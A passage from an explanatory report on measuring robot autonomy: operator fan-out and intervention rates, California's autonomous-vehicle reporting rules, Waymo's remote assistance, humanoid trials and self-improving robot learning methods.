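| Attempts per failure | 4.8 | 60 |
| Neglect time | 9.6 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Neglect time ÷ recovery time | 3.2 | 40 |
| Robots per operator | About 4 | 41 |

The success rate rose from 79% to 98%, while the number of robots per operator (fan-out) rose almost tenfold. Fan-out depends on how rare failures are, so the last few percentage points matter far more than the earlier ones. Cutting failures from two to one would raise the success rate only from 98.3% to 99.2%, but it would double the neglect time again.

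Forty-one is the maximum, though, and it leaves the operator no spare time. To avoid delays, each robot would have to fail just as the operator finished with the previous one. If failures come at random and recovery times vary, some robots have to wait. In a standard queueing model with the same averages, about 36 of the 41 robots are working at any moment, and a robot that fails waits an average of 14 minutes before the operator starts on it. A company that couldn't tolerate such delays would give each operator fewer robots.

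Failures may also happen at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved and that one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Staffing based on the average day is inadequate on a day like this. Fong and colleagues treated intervention response time as a separate measure. They split it into the time to deliver the robot's request, the time for the operator to notice it, the time to understand the situation and plan, and the time to act.

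### How much a short test can establish

Two failures are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. The observed rate is 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5.9%. (This is a Wilson interval, which works well for proportions near zero and which *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses in its charts.) At the bottom of that range, the robot fails once in 218 attempts and one operator could in theory serve 146 robots. At the top, it fails once in 17 attempts and the operator could serve 12. The table's estimate of 41 robots is therefore much less certain than it looks. For the policy with 25 failures, the same calculation gives three to six robots.

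A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A robot with a perfect record over 120 trials could still fail about once in 40 attempts. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

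If we treat the 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher run as separate trials, the rule allows a failure rate of up to about 5% per action. But customers care about whole loads, and the run recorded only one. A robot that fails at 95 loads out of 100 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on a single recorded attempt.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work. The 120 phone-packing trials used two robots of the same model and the same kinds of parts. The interval covers only chance variation within that setup, so it doesn't apply to a different box or a badly lit warehouse.

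### How the figures mislead

The most obvious way to improve a figure is to run the machine in easier conditions, as with the delivery robot that moved to the campus. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Companies sensibly start where their machines work best, so a falling figure may mean that a company has expanded to harder places, and a rising one that it has withdrawn from them. Comparing results for the same kind of road or kitchen removes much of this problem.

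Intervention counts can leave out remote advice entirely. Suppose a pavement robot stops at roadworks ten times in an eight-hour day, and each time a remote worker draws a path around them on a screen, which the robot then steers itself along. If the company counts only the times a person took over the steering, it can accurately report no interventions that day. Counting the advice as well gives one intervention every 48 minutes, which is the figure a buyer needs to work out how many remote workers to hire.

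Videos raise a different problem because companies choose which attempts to publish. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and one success is enough for a good video. An uncut recording can establish that nobody stepped in during that attempt, but it can't establish the success rate unless the company also reports the other four attempts, or announces the test in advance and publishes whatever happens.

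Human resets are easy to miss because they happen between attempts. In the phone-packing study, operators reset the scene and labelled the outcomes during training. A factory would have to pay someone to do the same job or build a machine for it. If a person spent one minute setting out new parts after every attempt, on top of the three minutes for each failure, one operator could handle about 2.9 robots with the better policy and about 2.2 with the worse one. The tenfold advantage almost disappears, although neither success rate has changed, because most of the operator's time now goes on resets. A conveyor that delivered the parts would therefore help much more than improving the policy further, which would hardly reduce the operator's work.

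### California's disengagement reports and their replacement

For years, the most widely available figures on interventions came from California, where companies testing self-driving vehicles had to file annual disengagement reports. Under the old definition in the State Assembly's paper, a disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take immediate manual control for safety. For driverless vehicles, it was a deactivation required for safety. Companies also reported the miles driven in autonomous mode, so readers could calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies by it.

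The ranking was weak for several reasons. Companies tested on different roads. The definition required judging whether safety called for a takeover, and a cautious driver might take over where a bolder one would wait. A company could therefore improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which could make testing more dangerous. The California DMV also didn't require the reports for operations under deployment permits, which companies need to run a commercial service, so the figures left out the vehicles that relied least on a driver.

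California has now abolished disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the Assembly's description. Commenters on the draft rules had argued that such reports were burdensome and made serious events hard to find among harmless ones.

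Companies must now report three kinds of event, along with the total miles their vehicles travel:

| Event | What companies must report | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it | Testing and deployment |
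| Hard braking | On roads with limits of 35 mph or more, the vehicle loses at least 3 m/s of speed while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second | Testing only |

The immobilization reports are the clearest improvement. They cover commercial services and must include how long the vehicle was stopped, what people tried before moving it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also record whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at the same time, which would help identify another event like the December power cut. The department can combine these reports with the mileage figures to calculate how often a driverless fleet gets stranded per mile.

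The new system-failure reports cover less than the old disengagement reports. They leave out precautionary takeovers, which suits a regulator looking for dangerous faults but makes independence harder to measure, because in each such takeover a person judged that the vehicle needed help. The definition also fits a broken sensor better than a poor decision by a learned policy. If every component works but the network misjudges a gap in traffic, it is unclear whether that counts as a "malfunction". A report is required only when a test driver takes over, so a vehicle with nobody in it would seem to generate no such reports, whatever permit it has.

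Remote advice remains the largest gap in these measurements. The rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers or brakes the vehicle in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives it information, advice or a revised task when it can't handle a situation. A stop counts as an immobilization if a remote driver has to move the vehicle, but apparently not if a remote assistant tells the vehicle how to proceed and it drives off by itself, however long the stop lasted.

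Before testing without a driver, companies must tell the department what triggers remote assistance, how quickly assistants respond and what information they see. These descriptions help the department judge whether an assistant could understand a problem in time, but they don't show how often assistants help the vehicles. To measure that, the department would need the number of remote-assistance sessions per mile, and preferably the minutes assistants spend on them.

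## What robots now do without an operator

Robotaxis have the longest public record of working without an operator. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with no human driver, according to the company's *Safety Impact* data. There is much less evidence for humanoid robots, often a few dozen trials in a research paper or a single video from a manufacturer.

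### Driverless taxis

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to California Public Utilities Commission data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, but they still count as independent execution because the cars drove them without an operator.

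Waymo also compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets. Per million miles, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo did this analysis itself, but outside researchers can repeat it because it uses crash reports that the company must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

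The human figures are less certain, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

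A low crash rate describes the whole service, including the people who advise the cars remotely, so it doesn't show that the cars needed no help. It also misses failures that end without a collision. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, but the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company then suspended freeway rides in every market, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo's crash comparison did not reveal this problem, and its human benchmark excludes freeways, so the good safety record applies to city streets.

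### Remote advice and remote driving

Robotaxi companies also employ people who help the cars remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies what these people do. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that most of the companies allow remote assistance but not remote driving, so the vehicle's own software continues to steer and brake.

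Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that nobody can control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. If an assistant doesn't answer a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's driving software sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation. An available agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds. The software keeps control of the car in the meantime and, according to Waymo, usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. It can follow, delay or reject any suggestion it receives. Waymo's letter to Markey cites a filmed case in which the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up and then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion.

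This division of work makes network delays less dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Sending an image to the Philippines and getting a command back would therefore take about half a second, not counting the agent's reaction time. A car at 30 mph travels almost seven metres in that time. A remote driver might brake too late for a child who ran into the road, but a remote assistant doesn't have to brake, because the software on board does it.

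Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph and fixed steering angles to get it out of a high-speed lane. In February 2026, the company said nobody had used this tool outside training.

Tesla goes further by letting staff drive its cars remotely. Its letter describes this as a last resort, which staff can begin only when a car is stopped or nearly so, and at no more than 10 mph. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include five collisions that followed a remote takeover, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek. In one case, a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In two others, the cars hit a parked SUV and a dumpster at about 1 mph or less. These crashes don't show whether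 remote drivers are worse than the software, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often they take over, and they do so in places where the software has already struggled.

Remote advice can also cause mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can easily reject a path when the car's sensors detect something in the way. But if it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

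### How much help the cars receive

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. But Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive.

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each week, the cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so they could spend at most about 106 seconds on the average ride, or 11 seconds on the average mile.

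We can't work out from this ceiling how many requests the cars make. Ten requests of ten seconds each on every ride would fit under it, and so would a 15-minute rescue on every tenth ride. The ceiling also leaves out anyone who goes to a stranded car in person.

With 3,000 cars and 70 agents, there are 43 cars per agent, but some of those cars are parked or charging. If cars in service average 15 mph, the weekly mileage implies that about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or 23 per agent. The fleet has also grown since February. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) sets out Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026, which add up to at least 3,600 cars in ten cities.

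Waymo's ratio of cars to remote staff supports only the claim that people spend little time on each ride. It doesn't prove, as the website HumanProgress argues, that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. A low ratio doesn't prove that cars need frequent help, either. HumanProgress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, whether or not the cars needed that many.

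Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Whether it would depends on what they claim, because a car that receives advice can still drive itself, but a service that needs regular advice can't grow without more advisers. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary.

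### A humanoid that picks up bowls

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a humanoid could walk up to an object in an unfamiliar room and pick it up. The robot was a Unitree G1, a model many research groups use. It succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%). The object was always a bowl, and the robot didn't have to bring it to anyone.

The policy learned entirely in simulation by copying a hand-written controller that performed 150,000 pick-ups in indoor scenes. The controller was given the exact position of the bowl, while the policy had only camera images and the state of the robot's body. The policy's success rate in simulated tests stopped improving after about 50,000 examples, when it reached 67%. It often reached for the bowl from too far away, because the controller had switched from walking to reaching based on information that the policy didn't receive.

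Rayyan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful pick-up and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to walk closer before reaching, and its success rate in simulation rose to 83%. On the real robot, successes rose from 17 in 30 to 22 in 30. The 95% confidence intervals, about 39–73% and 56–86%, overlap so much that the real trials alone don't establish an improvement. The simulated tests, with 100 trials for each policy, make one more likely.

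The result also depends on which network processes the camera images. When the researchers swapped in another common one, the imitation-trained policy failed all ten real-world attempts at the full task. A version for many kinds of object had a 62% success rate in simulation. On the real robot it fetched several kinds, but the researchers describe it as noticeably less robust and give no success rate. A separate controller handles balance and never adapts to the task, so the robot can't brace itself to lift something heavy.

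The robot worked without an operator in rooms it had not encountered in training, but it failed about one attempt in four, so a person would still have to stay nearby. Readers can judge its reliability from the published trials.

### General-purpose models in charge of robots

HomeBody, Huh and colleagues' kitchen humanoid, is a G1 robot. OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra controls its library of ready-made skills. After each action, the model receives the outcome and can revise its next decision.

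Astra chose the viewpoints while the robot explored the kitchen, and used the resulting images and measurements to build a simulated copy of the room. Huh and colleagues then asked the robot to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. The robot had to work out which objects the request covered, make repeated trips and keep track of what remained to be done, all without being given a list of movements.

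The two filmed tasks, tidying the kitchen and fetching medicine, show that this arrangement can work in one unfamiliar kitchen, but not how often it would work in others. The robot is also limited to the skills in its library. If a carton leaked, Astra might recognise the mess, but the library has no skill for wiping it up.

In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, argues that a company can't simply run a robot on a language model, because no collection of movement data is comparable to the text on the internet. HomeBody doesn't contradict this, because Astra chooses what to pick up, while separate skills control how the robot does it.

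A year earlier, general-purpose models were often poor even at choosing what to do. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with no arms, to test planning rather than dexterity. The robot had to help deliver butter, and its tasks included finding the packages, identifying the one likely to contain butter and waiting for someone to take it. Each model attempted six tasks five times each. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts (40%).

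Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout in advance controlled the same robot through a web page and averaged 95%. The hardware could therefore do the job, and the models accounted for most of the gap.

Many of the failures were social. In one task, the recipient had left the spot marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to notice and ask where he was. Every model failed all five attempts. In another task, Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing the delivery, before anyone had confirmed taking the butter.

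Other failures were physical, and some attempts ended with the robot going down stairs because the model had no information that the robot had wheels. In one case, a model drove the robot off the edge while moving closer to photograph the stairs as a warning to the researchers.

Developers have since released much stronger models, including Astra. HomeBody suggests these models are better at directing robots, but it used a different robot and different tasks, so it doesn't measure the improvement since Butter-Bench.

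### Homes and factories

Scores on broader tests of household work are still low. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) reports figures from Stanford's AI Index. The best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities. The best method averaged 89.4% on RLBench, whose tasks are more controlled.

Both benchmarks are simulations, so the headline's 88% isn't a failure rate for robots in real homes. Compounding errors could help explain the gap between the two. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 20-step chore only 12% of the time.

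A company could get around this problem by selling a humanoid that does a few chores by itself and having a remote operator do the rest. The owner would get the chores done, and the company would get recordings to train on. But the operator would have to work for as long as the chore lasted, whereas a robotaxi's assistant can move on after a few seconds. If each humanoid needed an operator for 12 minutes in every hour, one operator could serve at most five humanoids. The owner would also need to know when a stranger was looking through the robot's cameras.

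It can be hard to tell from a video whether a humanoid has a teleoperator. *Physical AI* describes systems that use the same humanoid, the G1, for teleoperation, data collection and autonomous work.

Factory and warehouse work is more repetitive, but outsiders can't easily watch it. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) reviews humanoid programmes at the logistics company GXO, the carmaker BMW, the robot maker UBTech and elsewhere. It describes the industry as moving from laboratory demonstrations to "bounded commercial deployment". It labels its figures by whether they come from independent bodies, customers or the companies selling the robots.

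A customer's figures are usually better evidence than a vendor's, because the customer has to run the factory with the robot. But even an accurate output figure, such as the number of boxes moved in a shift, doesn't show how often staff intervened.

A roboticist who once expected home robots to take at least 15 years told Scientific American that they are now at least six years away. The roboticist pointed out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but customers couldn't buy a ride until many years later. A humanoid that works well in a video may similarly need years more work before a company can leave it alone in someone's kitchen.

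### How to check a demonstration

*Whole-body humanoid loco-manipulation*, a project page for a system called OpenHLM, states that an autonomous vision-language-action (VLA) model, not a teleoperator, controlled the robot in an outdoor run. This disclosure is useful, but a complete one would also cover anyone who advised the robot, reset the objects or stood ready to take over. In California, for example, all of Tesla's robotaxis have safety drivers, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, so even a perfect ride there wouldn't show a passenger how the car would perform alone.

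Outside testers could check for a remote operator by cutting the robot's network connection. If the robot carried on with the chore, nobody was teleoperating it over that connection. Stopping would not prove that someone had been, because some robots rely on AI models that run on distant computers.

Viewers of even an uncut video can miss a person helping the robot unless the whole robot and the people around it stay in view. Viewers also need to know the playback speed, because sped-up video makes a robot look faster than it is. HomeBody's clip of a robot taking an object from a drawer is labelled as running at 14 times normal speed and then at four times.

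A score from repeated trials may not measure how often the robot completed the task. OpenHLM's project page reports 87.5% "progress" on a task that involves putting two pieces of fruit in separate containers. If placing one piece earns partial credit, that score could be much higher than the share of attempts in which the robot placed both.

Understanding Robots points out that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so a robotaxi could be much worse than a person and still complete 100 rides without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of about 3% per ride.

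The setting can make a task easier in ways that a video doesn't show. A writer for Understanding Robots who tried Zoox in San Francisco had to start the ride outside the company's storefront and end it at one of about a dozen destinations that Zoox had chosen. A stronger test uses places and objects that the developers haven't tried. FetchMan's test used new rooms but not new bowls.

Outside testers are most useful when they check the claim in dispute. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme and confirmed that its practices met an industry standard for such programmes. The audit supports Waymo's claim that its staff advise the cars and don't drive them, but the public can't learn from it how often staff give advice.

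By these checks, the best published evidence of robots working independently is for driving taxis on city streets. Research trials support narrower claims about humanoids. Claims that humanoids can do household chores or work factory shifts unaided rest largely on companies' own accounts.

| Task and setting | Evidence | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi on city streets (Waymo) | Over 270 million miles, state data on rides, crash reports to a federal regulator | Rate of remote advice |
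| Driving a taxi on freeways (Waymo) | A commercial service until its suspension in November 2026 | Proof that the cars stay out of active construction zones |
| Walking to a bowl and grasping it (FetchMan) | 22 successes in 30 trials, in unseen rooms | Real-world success rates for other objects, and outside testing |
| Tidying a kitchen and fetching medicine (HomeBody) | Researchers' films from one unseen kitchen | Success rates across many kitchens |
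| Emptying and reloading a dishwasher (Figure) | The company's account of one run | Repeated runs in other homes, with outside observers |
| Factory and warehouse work by humanoids | Figures from customers and vendors | Intervention logs that outsiders can check |

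## Learning without a teacher

Robots that improve with practice usually still need people's help. If a robot is to learn to pack phones into boxes, for example, somebody has to choose that task and show the robot how to do it. During practice, a person may take over when the robot is about to fail, judge whether each box is packed well enough, and unpack it so that the robot can try again. Somebody may also check each new version of the policy before the robot runs it.

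These inputs take very different amounts of work. Demonstrating phone packing takes a trained operator two or three minutes of full attention, while judging a finished box takes a glance. A developer that calls its robot "self-improving" may have removed any one of these inputs and kept the rest, so we need to ask about each one separately.

### RECAP: learning from labelled attempts

In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, the training method behind its π*0.6 model. Amin and colleagues used it to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso on a commercial machine. Each round of training has five steps:

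1. Robots attempt the task with the current policy. On some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Engineers train the value function on all the attempts so far, so that it predicts from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success.
4. A program marks the actions with higher advantages, meaning those that turned out better than expected.
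5. Engineers retrain the policy on all the actions with the marks as an extra input, and set that input to "positive" for the robot's next attempts.

The reward depends only on the label and the time taken. If T is the last step of an attempt, the reward at step t is:

- 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded
- −C if t = T and the attempt failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

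The rewards from any moment to the end add up to minus the number of steps the robot still needed, or to a much lower number if it failed. The same formula works for coffee and shirt tasks, so engineers don't have to design a new reward for every task.

To take an example with invented numbers, let C be 1,000 and suppose the robot is holding a filter full of ground coffee. Nine times in ten it succeeds after another 200 steps, for a total of −200, and one time in ten it fails after 50 steps, for a total of −1,050. The average, −285, is the value of the position. If the robot spends the next 20 steps locking the filter into the machine, failure becomes less likely and the value rises to −190. The advantage of those actions is −20 − 190 + 285, or +75, so they get a positive mark. If the robot instead spills some of the coffee and the value falls to −600, the advantage is −335 and the mark is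 negative. An action can therefore get a positive mark by saving time or by making failure less likely.

People influence the marks as well as the labels. RECAP gives every human correction a positive mark, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts correct well. Each round adds to the data but restarts training from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, because Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped to prevent drift.

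Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and the most varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rates. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The trained model also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These long runs are evidence of the policy's endurance, but they give little indication of how much of its skill came from its own practice.

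Two other experiments give better evidence on whether robots can learn without corrections. In the first, robots folded T-shirts and shorts for two rounds of 300 attempts with nobody taking over, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. In the second, harder test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up, and it started in a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

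Box assembly needed more help. Each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which experts could intervene. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled by the end of the second. Corrections help partly because RECAP doesn't deliberately search for new solutions. It relies on random variation in the policy's movements and on people. If the robot never makes the right movement, the value function has nothing to mark as good, but an operator can supply that movement in seconds.

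Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system "is not fully autonomous", because people still label outcomes, intervene with corrections and reset the scene between attempts. In the shirt-folding experiments, people did not correct the system, but they still had to label outcomes and reset the scene.

### A fleet that updates every few minutes

RECAP alternates between collecting a batch of attempts and retraining, while *Learning While Deploying* does both at once. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy across eight tasks. Four involved restocking grocery shelves and coolers, and the others were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. A central computer trained the policy on the robots' pooled attempts and sent them a new version every 50 training steps. This stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

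The new versions went out automatically, without a person approving them. That matters for any rule that certifies robots one version at a time. The researchers also acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety while the robot is moving. People did watch the robots during training and could take over.

The headline average success rate of 95% combines two kinds of score. Each grocery attempt was scored as a success or a failure. On the longer tasks, assessors gave each stage 1 point if the robot completed it cleanly, half a point if it needed a second try or made a small mistake, and nothing if it failed. In a six-stage tea-making routine, a robot that always needed a second try at one stage but completed the rest cleanly would score 92% and serve tea every time, while one that completed five stages cleanly but always failed the last would score 83% and never finish. The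 fleet's average of 91% on the long tasks is therefore not the share of drinks and shoeboxes it completed.

The average score was 76% after imitation alone, 88% after reinforcement learning on stored data, and 95% after the four hours of practice. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came before the fleet began practicing. The stored data included the robots' own earlier attempts, but also demonstrations and "play" sessions in which people steered the robots into situations where they tended to fail. So people were choosing what the robots would learn from even during the reinforcement learning on stored data.

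### Replacing corrections with the fleet's own successes

In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* introduced Collective Experience Learning, which relies even less on experts. After the initial training, nobody demonstrates anything or takes control of the robots. The robots copy their own successes, and their failures determine which successes they copy most.

When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments, typically keeping the ten best matches. It then extends each match by about a second in both directions, so that the policy also learns how to get into and out of the difficult moment. Training uses these stretches more often than the rest of the data. If one robot keeps jamming a charger against the edge of the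 box, the shared policy is trained more on examples of other robots sliding it in. The method uses a label for each attempt and no value function.

This selection is essential. In a phone-packing test with 16 robots, the full method succeeded 86.7% of the time. When the researchers turned off the search and trained on all successes equally, the success rate was 64.2%, below the 79.2% the policy had started with.

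The researchers tested each final policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before shared practice | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
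| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The flower result went from two failures to one, which is too small a change to show improvement by itself. The other improvements are large, and the final policies also beat six human teleoperators controlling the same kind of robot. The teleoperators succeeded at phone packing 75% of the time. Copying only the successful attempts let the robots get past the usual limit of imitation.

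Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 16 robots practising six times as long would have done as well as 96. With only eight robots, the policies for stool assembly and phone packing ended up worse than they started. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. A household couldn't expect these results from the practice of a single robot.

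The robots also needed a lot of teaching before they practised alone. Their average success rate across the five tasks was 36.3% after demonstrations and 81.0% after a further stage in which operators took over to correct mistakes. Unaided practice then raised it to 97.3%. The operators' corrections added almost three times as many percentage points as practice did, so they were more important for getting the robots to a usable standard. Practice was more important for making them reliable, because it eliminated 86% of the failures that remained after the corrections, while the corrections had eliminated 70% of those that remained after the demonstrations.

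Even the practice stage needed a lot of human labour. In one day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, while people labelled the outcomes, reset the scenes and watched for safety problems. All the robots stopped between noon and one o'clock, when the operators had lunch. If labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, they would have taken 82 hours in total, enough to keep 12 people busy for the whole run.

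### Robots that judge their own attempts

A robot could practise without a person present if it could tell for itself whether it had succeeded. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for simple tasks. The team completed the project at Google DeepMind in April 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

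They trained a model on human demonstrations to do two things: imitate the movements, and predict from a camera image how many steps remained until the goal. That second ability supplies the reward. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for an action is:

r = d(o before the action, g) − d(o after the action, g)

An action earns +3 if the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, and −4 if the object slides the wrong way and the prediction rises from 40 to 44. When the prediction drops below a very small number, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it, so nobody has to label anything. The predictions can reflect fine detail. In a simulated peg-insertion task, they changed as soon as the socket began to slip out of the gripper, although the slip was barely visible in one camera view and invisible in the others.

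In the main physical experiment, three or four robot arms pushed coloured blocks around tables, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". A program chose the instructions. One person looked after all the arms and had to step in only if a block fell off a table or the blocks on a table had not been shuffled for five minutes. After about 20 hours, the success rate had risen from roughly 62% to 87%. The extra practice involved about 3% as many attempts as the block-to-block attempts in the full demonstration dataset.

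The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which appeared nowhere in the demonstrations. A banana is harder to push because it spins when the arm hits it off-centre. After about eight hours of practice on two arms, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned a technique nobody had demonstrated, pushing at the middle or the tips so that the banana didn't rotate.

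This is good evidence of independent learning, but the learning was modest. The policy already succeeded at most banana tasks before it practised them, so it was refining an existing ability to push things. Pushing is also unusually convenient to practise because the robot can start the next instruction wherever the banana ends up, whereas a packed phone box has to be unpacked before the robot can try again.

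The model's judgement also depends on what the cameras show. In the peg-insertion task, no camera view showed whether the peg had reached the bottom of the socket, so the researchers had the simulator add a reward when it did. A physical robot would have needed another sensor or a person to check. Errors in self-assigned rewards can teach a robot the wrong behaviour, a risk discussed in later sections.

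### Robots that propose their own tasks

In all these systems, people decided what the robots should practise. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to make part of that decision. Over seven months, 53 of Google DeepMind's wheeled, one-armed robots attempted tasks about 77,000 times in four office buildings, with more than 20 running at the busiest times.

A robot drove around until it found some objects. One model described the scene, including objects such as a sponge, a napkin and a snack, and a language model proposed tasks involving them. The language model then checked its proposals against a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Some rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or that needed two arms. The system picked one of the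 remaining tasks at random. Ahn and colleagues note that prompting a model well does not guarantee safety, so they added conventional safety controls, and one person supervised three to five of the mobile robots.

Ahn and colleagues describe the robots as proposing their own goals, but the robots had little ability to achieve them:

| Who or what controlled the arm | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
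| A hand-written picking program | 73,293 | 21% |
| A human teleoperator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% |

The learned policy made about 1% of the attempts and succeeded around 44 times. It didn't improve while the robots worked. AutoRT was a way of collecting varied data, which the researchers later used to train another model.

The results also show why choosing tasks freely makes practice harder. The robots received more than 6,650 different instructions, an average of fewer than 12 attempts per instruction. At RT-2's success rate, that would give about one success for every two tasks, so a method that learns from successes would have almost nothing to learn from. Policies have improved greatly since 2024, so the same robots would do better today. But RECAP, *Learning While Deploying* and Collective Experience Learning all improved performance by having robots repeat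 a few tasks, chosen by people, hundreds or thousands of times.

### Improving at a task and acquiring a goal

The banana robot discovered a new technique, but this did not bring it closer to having aims of its own. The goal, g, came with the instruction, and training changed only how the policy responded to it. After eight hours, the robot was better at moving a banana to the left of the table when told to, but no more likely to move it to the right without being told.

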